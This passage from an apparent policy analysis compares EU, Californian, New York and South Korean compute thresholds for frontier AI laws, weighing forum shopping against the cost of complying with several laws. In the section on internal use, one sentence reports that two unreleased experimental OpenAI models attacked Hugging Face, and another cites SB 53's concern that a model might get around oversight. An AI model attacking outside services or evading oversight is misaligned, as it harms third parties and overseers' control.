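If a Canadian company trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would fall below the Californian, New York and South Korean thresholds, so those jurisdictions' frontier duties wouldn't apply whatever the company did with it. Only the EU's systemic-risk duties could apply, and the company would have four ways to deal with them.

A developer could train a model in Canada and sell it in the EU, but European law would still apply in full, and the developer would have to appoint a representative in the EU before the sale. It is less clear when its duties would begin. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks if the model will pass 10^25. A company that decided to enter Europe only after training could not have met that deadline, and the guidelines don't explain what it should have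 done. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties that apply before a model reaches the market, but offered no significant explanation.

A Canadian company could train a model in the EU and sell it only elsewhere. The EU AI Act's duties for models would then probably not apply, even if the data center were in Paris, because Article 2(8) exempts development before a model is placed on the EU market. But if a customer in Brazil built the model into a product and sold it in Europe, the European Commission's guidelines would treat the model as placed on the EU market. The Canadian company would be responsible for it unless the company had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it had, the customer would be responsible.

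The company could publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) from Canada for anyone to download. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for direct download on the Union market counts as placing it on that market, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. The company might add a license term forbidding use in Europe. The guidelines accept a clear exclusion of the Union market when another company builds the model into a product, but they don't settle whether a license term is enough when any European can download the files. A university could also argue that its release was not a commercial activity.

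Finally, it could keep the model for internal use, where the text is least clear. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that never leaves the company still counts as placed on the market if its products or services depend on the model's internal work, or if that work affects the rights of people in the EU. This would cover a bank that used the model to decide on Europeans' loans, and might cover a developer that used it to write code or produce training data for a product sold in Europe. The company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, but it is doubtful whether that includes research meant to improve a commercial product.

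The other laws apply once the model is larger. The table assumes that the same company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns more than $500 million a year and meets South Korea's two extra conditions. The EU column also applies to the smaller model.

| Choice | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train in Canada, sell only in the EU | Yes | Yes as worded, but doubtful without a link to the state | No | No |
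| Train in the EU, sell only elsewhere | No, unless a customer's product brings the model in | Yes, if sold there | Yes, if sold there | Yes, if sold there |
| Publish the weights from Canada | Yes | Yes | Probably, once people run the model there | Probably, if it affects Korean users |
| Keep the model for internal use in Canada | Unclear | Yes as worded, with the same doubt | No | Probably not |

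Moving the training run changes almost nothing in the table. A developer can escape the EU's law only by giving up European customers or releasing nothing.

### What developers have done

A developer's choice of jurisdiction supports the case for one threshold only if a difference between thresholds caused it. Developers have held models back from Europe, threatened to leave California and built enormous data centers in places without AI laws, but each time they did so for reasons other than a difference in thresholds.

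Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. An article in ProMarket treats Meta's delay as early evidence that divergent rules are splitting the market. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features in June 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, reportedly mainly because privacy law limited its use of Europeans' data for training.

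Meta's choices in 2024 are good evidence that the threshold did not cause it to withhold models from Europe. In July, days after the EU published the AI Act, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. In September it denied Europeans a license to the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 series, one of which had only 11 billion parameters and was far below the threshold. If the threshold had driven these decisions, Meta should have withheld the 405B model and licensed the 11-billion-parameter one. However, the duties were still distant. According to the Commission, developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

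PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The refusal was a protest and did not require Meta to leave the EU market, since a developer can show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. US law can also keep models from Europeans. CSIS reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen.

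Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. The draft Act then had no compute threshold. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help companies, because the bill was not limited to those headquartered in the state. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over opposition to the company's restructuring. That dispute was about charity law, and OpenAI stayed.

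Electricity, space and tax breaks have drawn developers to the largest training sites. In 2024, xAI built its Colossus data center in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, where it could get a large building and electricity quickly. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047 that summer. OpenAI's partners chose Abilene, Texas, which had land, wind power and a large property-tax reduction. Meta chose rural Louisiana, where the local utility planned new gas plants for the site and the state exempted data centers from sales tax. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi depended on American permission to export advanced chips.

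Electricity costs can matter more than a good deal of regulation when a developer chooses where to train a model. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If electricity costs five cents more per kilowatt-hour in Europe than in Texas, running the data center in Europe costs about $438 million more a year. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, so a five-cent difference is plausible. A developer that trains in Texas to save money still has to obey the AI Act when it sells in Europe.

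No one has documented a developer relocating because of a compute threshold. Companies rarely publish all their reasons, and such a case has had little time to appear because the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues found late and missing releases in the EU and UK, but the UK has no compute threshold, which suggests that other causes matter.

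Governments might still weaken their rules because developers threaten to leave, even if none do. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he also objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, which isn't a reason to raise the threshold. Opponents of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, won lighter duties and a narrower scope, but the compute threshold didn't change. If California was competing for developers, it did so by changing the duties and which companies they covered, and it could have done the same under a shared compute threshold.

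### How well market access holds developers

The main reply to the fear of forum shopping is that developers want to sell in large markets. Suppose that complying with a country's law costs a developer C, that training in another country costs an extra R, and that selling in the country earns a profit of M. The developer will avoid the law if

C > R, where the law applies to training in the country

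C > M, where the law applies to sales in the country

The earlier example of risk tolerance used a cost of $5 million per model. If a training run costs $22 million and processors abroad cost 4 percent more, R is under $1 million, so a country whose law applied only to local training would lose the run. If the law applied to sales instead, the developer would stay if it earned $300 million from that market, but not if it earned $3 million. Applying the law to sales therefore works well for a market as large as the EU but less well for a small country. A small country that wants a strict threshold has a stronger reason than the EU to agree on one with its neighbors.

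A large market has less influence outside its borders than within them. Companies sometimes adopt the strictest country's standard worldwide because that is cheaper than making several versions, as Apple did with charging ports after an EU law required a common type. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. CSIS doubts that this effect explains why AI laws have become more alike, and attributes the similarity to the same companies, experts and campaigners joining every debate. The EU can keep its own threshold without persuading other countries to adopt it.

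The reply also fails for a developer with no sales or assets in Europe. If such a developer publishes its model's weights, the AI Act probably applies, but the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. The Commission could ask repositories to remove the files, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

Models kept for internal use are a more serious weakness, because a company can profit from them without selling access, by using them to write software, do research or train its next model. It may lose little revenue by holding a model back for a few months, and doing so may postpone its duties under EU rules until release. Unreleased models can still be dangerous. The two that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

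California's law goes further than the EU's on internal use, despite having a higher threshold. Under SB 53, a large developer's published safety framework must cover the risks of using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York has a similar duty for models developed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer of an internal model above 10^26 could avoid New York's law by keeping the model and its computers out of the state, which is the kind of move that supporters of one threshold expect.

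A shared threshold would therefore be most useful for models that never reach a market, but only if countries also agreed that training or internal use is enough to bring a developer under the law. If every country adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but applied it only to models on its market, a developer could still train a model with far more compute and use it internally without having to report it to anyone.

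## The case for one threshold: the cost of complying with several

Most developers sell more or less the same model everywhere, and they have to comply with the law in each market. After a company has tested its model for one government, another may want the results in a different format and by a different deadline. The extra work costs money and takes time from people who could be testing models, without making the model safer. Supporters of a single threshold say it would let developers do the work once.

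In the United States, this complaint is mostly about the states. State AI regulation grew again in 2026, according to a technology trade body's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that many state bills impose costs far outside the state, even on small developers with no ties there, and that these costs outweigh the benefits inside it. The Reason Foundation warned that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers could face "a dozen different playbooks." A draft federal bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

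Much of the complaint about compliance costs concerns laws that have no compute threshold. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that must satisfy California's record-keeping rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's bias audits. All three requirements would still apply if every government adopted the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

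### Where the cost comes from

According to *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, companies covered by both European and Californian law need a strategy for the differences between them. They first have to find out which laws apply. Comparing a model's compute with two numbers takes minutes, but checking the rest of each definition takes longer. Lawyers have to work out whether the company has placed the model on the EU market, whether it operates the model in New York, and whether the model meets South Korea's two extra conditions. California's revenue test includes affiliates, as Freshfields points out, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company can count as large. Lawyers would have to answer these questions even if every country set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

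The company also has to count its compute. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total is 1.07 × 10^26 in the EU but could reasonably be 9.5 × 10^25 in California, whose definition doesn't mention synthetic data. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the two jurisdictions would have the same threshold, but this model could still be above it in the EU and below it in California. Keeping two totals is fairly easy, because the company can log each activity once and add up different entries for each government. But it would have to keep both until the governments also agreed on how to count compute.

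Preparing documents probably costs more. The EU and California both expect a safety framework describing how a company assesses and limits severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice submit theirs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, while California requires large developers to publish theirs. Freshfields thinks companies that already meet the EU's requirements will be "well-positioned" to meet California's. But according to CSIS, the EU's code covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out. The EU also requires developers to keep records for ten years, while the usual period in the frameworks CSIS compared is the model's lifetime plus five years.

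A single incident can also trigger several reporting deadlines. Under the EU's code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. California's deadline is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours. New York also applies a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the New York law "another unique state standard," although the law has the same compute threshold as California's.

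A developer whose model is close to a threshold has to decide whether to treat it as covered. A wrong guess can cost up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, in the EU. Different thresholds create two ranges where coverage is uncertain, but a model can be in only one at a time. A shared threshold would leave one such range, where a wrong guess could break all five laws at once.

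### What five laws might cost

Suppose that complying with the first law costs a developer $2 million, and that 80 percent of the work for each further law repeats what the developer has already done. Each further law then adds only $400,000, so five laws cost $3.6 million instead of $10 million. If F is the cost of the first law, n the number of laws and s the share of repeated work, then

total cost = F × [1 + (n − 1) × (1 − s)]

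The result depends heavily on s. Five laws cost $10 million with no overlap, $6 million with 50 percent overlap, and $2.4 million with 95 percent. No one seems to have measured the actual overlap. It is probably very high among the three American states, which share most of their definitions, and lower between those states and the EU. Illinois's yearly audits are largely new work for a company that has complied only with the other laws.

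Different thresholds don't necessarily raise the cost of complying. The next table keeps the 80 percent overlap and assumes that both developers sell everywhere, earn more than $500 million a year and meet South Korea's extra conditions.

| Thresholds, once all five laws apply | Cost for a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Cost for a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As they are now | $2 million (EU only) | $3.6 million |
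| All at 10^25 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| All at 10^26 | $0 | $3.6 million |

A single threshold saves the developer of the larger model nothing, since all five laws apply to that model either way. It saves the developer of the smaller model $2 million if governments settle on 10^26, but costs it another $1.6 million if they settle on 10^25. That developer therefore has more reason to want a high threshold than a shared one. David Sacks's objection to 10^25 is also about the threshold's level, since it would apply just as much if every country used it.

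The developer of the larger model could save up to $1.6 million if all five governments adopted identical duties and accepted the same documents, which they could do without changing their thresholds. California, New York and Illinois have already taken a similar approach by letting developers meet some state duties through equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

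### How many developers are between the thresholds

The difference between a 10^25 and a 10^26 threshold directly affects only developers with models between the two. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25, which ends around mid-2025, gives compute estimates for 25 of them. Of these, 23 are between the two thresholds and two are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently exclude from the list.

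Ten of the 12 developers on the list had no model estimated above 10^26. Seven of these were Google, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, which can all afford a compliance department. The other three were start-ups: Inflection in the United States, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

Later counts are hard to reconcile with that list. CSIS writes that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 and around 15 between the thresholds. Epoch AI had listed more a year earlier, so the later count presumably covers a narrower group. CSIS also places OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above 10^26, while Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error that large could move GPT-4.5 across California's threshold.

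In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will have released by the end of each year. They projected the computing power available for AI, estimated how much of it would go into training, and divided that between larger and smaller models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses. The last column shows the difference between the two medians.

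| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 38 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 53 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 70 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 84 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 and 80 as plausible extremes.

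Both forecasts look too high so far for the largest models. The three models CSIS counted in May 2026 would have been at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. One likely reason is that developers changed course. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and that OpenAI then broke its pattern of making each new GPT model roughly 100 times larger than the last. Continuing that pattern with GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training.

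The other likely reason is that many companies don't publish their compute, so outsiders can't count all the large models. None of the three models that CSIS lists above 10^26 is a Claude model, but Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, which suggests that some used more. So there are probably more than three models above 10^26, and the number between the thresholds could be from about 15 to more than 50.

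As the richest laboratories move past 10^26 and computing gets cheaper, smaller companies may take their place between the thresholds. The cost argument would then be stronger, because these companies can least afford to comply with several thresholds.

### Why small developers pay more

A small company needs about as much time to write a safety framework as a large one. In the example above, the first law's $2 million would be 4 percent of revenue for a start-up that earns $50 million a year, but 0.1 percent for a company that earns $2 billion. Fortune makes the same point when it objects to estimates that assume compliance costs grow in proportion to company size.

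*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act from salaries, expert interviews and costs in other regulated industries. The components of the estimate add up to about €980,000 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The larger model takes more than eight times as much investment to build, but its compliance cost is less than 50 percent higher, so compliance falls from 0.42 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

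The Future Society called these costs negligible. Some of its assumptions were cautious, such as San Francisco salaries and five extra employees for several months. But it compared the costs with an investment figure that includes buying the hardware and paying the developer's staff for a year. A rented training run of 10^25 FLOP might now cost $22 million, and compliance would be around 5 percent of that. The estimate was also based on a draft of the Act, and the final version has different duties.

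Only the American states limit their heavier duties to developers above a certain revenue, so a small developer's largest compliance cost will probably come from the EU. A shared threshold would help that developer only if it were set above the compute used to train its model. A similar revenue test in the EU could help it wherever the threshold was set.

### What the published estimates measure

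Official estimates of the time needed to comply with frontier AI rules are low. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to spend 5,000 hours a year in total on a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden's executive order. That would be about 333 hours per company if all 15 were covered. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade bodies told the department that its estimate was far too low.

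Will Rinehart of AEI, a think tank often critical of regulation, asked three chatbots to imagine they were compliance officers, and they put the first year's work at 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used the same method to estimate 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year of the RAISE Act and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for lawyers in a study of privacy rules, the highest estimate comes to roughly $280,000. That is much less than the $2 million in the example, even though the bill the chatbots read still required independent audits, which New York later dropped.

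These numbers are closer to guesses than to measurements because they come from chatbots, which lack data on what companies actually spend. Government estimates can be poor too. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 official paperwork estimates that found one was too low by as much as $270 million.

Fortune repeats a much higher figure, claiming that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. The number appears to come from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites for a cost of "up to" 17 percent under the EU AI Act. The study concerned high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the 17 percent was an upper limit for companies that had none of the required controls. The estimate covers only one law, so it can't show how much more a company pays when several laws differ.

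The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of laws costs is about privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), Castro, Dascoli and Diebold estimated that state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. They wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies.

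The estimate assumes that all 50 states pass their own laws. By 2025 only about 20 had done so, and many had borrowed heavily from one another. By the formula above, complying with 50 laws costs 50 times as much as complying with one if the laws have nothing in common, but only 10.8 times as much if 80 percent of the work repeats. ITIF's underlying model also includes losses such as less effective advertising, which a single strict federal law could cause too.

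Totals like this depend mainly on how many businesses have to comply. AEI, again using chatbots, estimated that a California bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade, and the whole economy anywhere from billions to the low trillions. Privacy laws apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses, whereas a compute threshold applies to perhaps a few dozen developers. If 50 models fell between the two thresholds and compliance cost $2 million per model, the total would be $100 million, a ten-thousandth of ITIF's ten-year figure.

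### Evidence from trade and mergers

Economists have better data on older kinds of regulation. Nordås's *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)* (2016), a study for the OECD, compared countries' rules for service industries pair by pair and calculated how many of them differed. Countries with more similar rules traded more services with each other, especially when their markets were otherwise open, which supports the general claim that regulatory differences are costly. But the index covers a long list of rules in each industry, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a difference in a single rule, such as a compute threshold.

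*Regulatory Divergence* (2018), by the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, estimated that differences in financial regulation cost the world economy about $780 billion a year. Business at OECD represents companies, not the OECD itself. The figure is based on a survey in which about 250 compliance leaders and other executives estimated their own institutions' costs.

Merger control is a closer comparison because national thresholds differ there too. Many countries require companies to report a planned merger when their sales or assets exceed a set amount. *A Tax on Mergers?* (2003), a PricewaterhouseCoopers study commissioned by the International Bar Association and the American Bar Association, surveyed companies that had been through merger reviews in several countries. They paid an average of about €3.3 million per deal in outside fees, mostly to lawyers, and the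 burden was proportionally heavier on small deals.

The survey shows that filing in many countries can be expensive, but a shared threshold would not have removed most of that expense. Each authority reviews a merger's effects on its own market, and merger thresholds usually depend on local sales, so countries with the same threshold would still review different deals. Companies must also often wait for approval before they merge, and the delay can cost more than the legal fees. By contrast, none of the five AI laws generally makes a developer wait for approval before it releases a model.

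### Following the strictest rule everywhere

A developer can avoid some duplicate work by following the strictest rule everywhere. This always works for thresholds, as long as the developer counts compute in the broadest way. A company that treats every model above 10^25 as covered will never overlook a law that starts at 10^26. The approach works for some duties too, since a report sent to California within 72 hours also meets the state's 15-day deadline.

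Following the strictest law is harder when no law is the strictest in every respect. New York has a shorter general reporting deadline than California, Illinois requires audits, the EU covers more risks, and California goes further than the EU on internal use. A company that combined the strictest parts of each would be following stricter rules than any one legislature has passed, and would probably pay more than it would to comply with any one of the laws. It would also send hurried reports to governments that were willing to wait for better ones. And it would still have to meet a few duties separately in each place, such as registering in New York or appointing a representative in the EU.

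Governments can also make conflicting demands. If the European Commission had asked its own experts to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models while the US export-control directive of June 2026 barred non-citizens from using them, Anthropic could hardly have complied with both.

Using one document everywhere can also create legal risks. Freshfields notes that California can fine a large developer that fails to follow the framework it has published. If a company published all its detailed European commitments, California could enforce those too, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to write a shorter framework for California, which would leave it with two documents to keep up to date.

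## The intermediate case: different numbers under shared rules

Much of the duplicate work for developers comes from differences in how countries count compute, what paperwork they require and when it is due. Governments could remove these differences without agreeing on a threshold. They could count compute the same way, set a maximum threshold that any country may go below, accept filings made to one another's regulators, or keep different thresholds for a few years and then compare results. Governments have tried all four arrangements in other fields, and some AI laws already include parts of them.

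### One way of counting, several numbers

Merger control shows how countries can share a method without sharing a number. The International Competition Network, founded in 2001, is a voluntary association of competition authorities. In its recommended practices on merger notification, the network advises countries to base thresholds on things a company can measure objectively, such as sales and assets, and not on market share, which depends on how a regulator defines the market. It also advises each country to require notification only of deals that have a material connection to it. The practices don't specify how large a deal must be before companies have to report it.

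Countries then set their own figures. Under its main test, the EU reviews a merger if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. Germany requires combined worldwide sales above €500 million, with one company selling more than €50 million in Germany and another more than €17.5 million. The companies' accountants can check both tests using the same books.

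A similar agreement on compute would list the activities whose compute counts and explain how to treat a model built on another developer's model. The same model could no longer be above 10^26 in the EU and below it in California. Each government would keep its own number, and the two thresholds would be easier to compare. An agreement modeled on the merger practices would also require a connection to the country, which SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention.

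Copying another law's wording doesn't guarantee the same compute count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, takes its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California's law. But it replaces California's "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification" in the list of what counts toward the compute total. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so lawyers could argue about what the phrase adds to the total. The bill leaves the criteria to the Commerce Department, which could adopt ones that California never intended.

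A voluntary method can also fail because governments ignore it. The network recommends against market-share tests for mergers, and Brazil dropped its test in 2012, but Spain still has one.

Defenders of divergence object that under a single counting method, all regulators would make the same mistakes. The EU now counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but if the agreed method left it out, every regulator would undercount the compute of the same models. The loss would be modest, because nested compute thresholds already share most of their blind spots. Governments could avoid it by agreeing only on categories of compute. Developers would report compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, and each government would decide which to add up. Harmonizers would gain less from this, since the same model could again have two totals. Harmonizers also object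 that even with a perfect common count, a developer whose model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would have the same reason to avoid the EU.

### A maximum that any country may go below

EU tax law sets a common maximum threshold and lets each country choose a lower one. Since January 2025, member countries may exempt a small business from value-added tax only if its yearly domestic sales are at most €85,000. A directive specifies which sales count. Italy uses the full €85,000, while Germany's limit for the previous year's sales is €25,000.

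If governments agreed that no compute threshold could exceed 10^26 FLOP, the EU could keep its threshold of 10^25, but no participating country could try 10^27. People who favor different thresholds as experiments or as insurance against mistakes would lose little, because both arguments support thresholds below the agreed maximum more strongly than thresholds above it.

Harmonizers reply that companies could still forum-shop within a permitted range. If two countries start at 10^25 and the maximum is 10^26, each could raise its threshold to attract the other's investment, and both could end up at the maximum. Setting the maximum at 10^25 would prevent this, but fewer governments would accept it. The German tax figure is mild evidence that countries don't always move to the maximum, although small shops can't move abroad as easily as a training run can.

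A maximum would also become outdated. It should probably fall as algorithms improve, but any government that benefits from the old figure could resist lowering it. EU tax directives, for instance, need unanimous agreement, so a single member state can block a change.

California couldn't sign a binding agreement of this kind on its own, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for compacts with foreign powers. A common maximum for the American states would have to come from the federal government, and federal lawmakers disagree about whether states should be free to set lower thresholds.

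### The American dispute over state laws

When Congress legislates on something that states already regulate, it can set a minimum level of protection that states may exceed, or it can replace the state rules with a federal one, which is the stronger form of preemption. A minimum level of protection means a maximum compute threshold, because a lower threshold covers more models. If Congress set that maximum at 10^26, California could lower its own threshold to 10^25 or add audits, but it couldn't exempt a model above 10^26 from the federal duties. If Congress replaced the state rules, California could do none of these things.

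Congress had enacted neither by early December 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration kept trying to limit these laws. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in its March 2026 legislative recommendations the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" ones.

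The next attempt was a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said these included a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

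The sponsors narrowed the clause over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. This version would probably block SB 53 but not California's training-data law. A court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets.

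The ban on state rules would cover more developers than the federal duties would. The duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban in section 9 covers any developer of any AI model. A state therefore couldn't require a safety report from the developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, even though that developer would have no duties under the federal law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the federal threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it if 10^26 proved too high.

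States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal filings and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. States' general laws would also remain in force, so California could still bring a case like its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. The bill keeps several enforcers, but they would all enforce the same set of duties, and a later Congress could repeal those duties in a single vote.

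The sponsors' reasons are mostly about cost and clarity. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork," and Trahan promises developers a single national standard. The sponsors also have a good argument about democracy, which is that the state laws reach developers in other states, so the strictest large state could in effect write the rule for the whole country under a federal floor.

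Opponents come from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in June. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July bill would still preempt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states' different approaches instead of treating them as an obstacle. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, which has a narrower preemption clause.

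Other proposals have followed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe an updated version of Trahan's bill that would set a floor. On November 19, three House members published the outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the state patchwork to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

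### California's promise to follow a federal definition

Under section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations "shall align" with any relevant definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. A voluntary federal program that isn't backed by a regulation probably wouldn't trigger the clause. The clause also wouldn't matter much if Congress displaced SB 53's duties, since the state's definitions would then have little effect.

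Suppose Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's definitions as a federal floor, letting states go further. The compute threshold would be the same as California's, but the test for a large developer would differ. The bill requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, while California requires $500 million in yearly revenue. A laboratory that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over those three years would be large only under the federal test. California's definition is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, so the department would have good reason to recommend the federal test.

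A harder case would arise if the Commerce Department raised the federal threshold to 10^27. California's department would have to consider whether matching it was consistent with a law meant to reduce catastrophic risk. If models between 10^26 and 10^27 still looked dangerous, it could recommend keeping 10^26. Under the clause, the state can therefore deliberately diverge but must give a reason, which no government with a compute threshold has yet had to do.

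### Accepting another government's filings

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a filing or assessment made for another regulator. Thresholds and duties can stay different, and the developer does less paperwork. California's SB 53 already has a version of this for incident reports, since the state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law, so California can still punish it. Without a federal law on frontier AI, however, there are few federal rules that California could accept in place of its own.

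Mutual recognition between California and the EU would need a new arrangement. Article 39 of the AI Act lets foreign bodies assess products for the European market if their country has an agreement with the EU, but the article covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a more ambitious system in which an international organization would certify whole jurisdictions, and participating countries would refuse AI products from those that failed.

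There are precedents for both partners. California and Quebec have accepted each other's carbon emission permits since 2014. The first Trump administration sued, but a federal court held in 2020 that the arrangement was not a forbidden treaty. The US Food and Drug Administration has been able to rely on drug-factory inspections by authorities in every EU country since 2019, after reviewing each country's inspectors, though the US and EU still approve medicines under their own rules.

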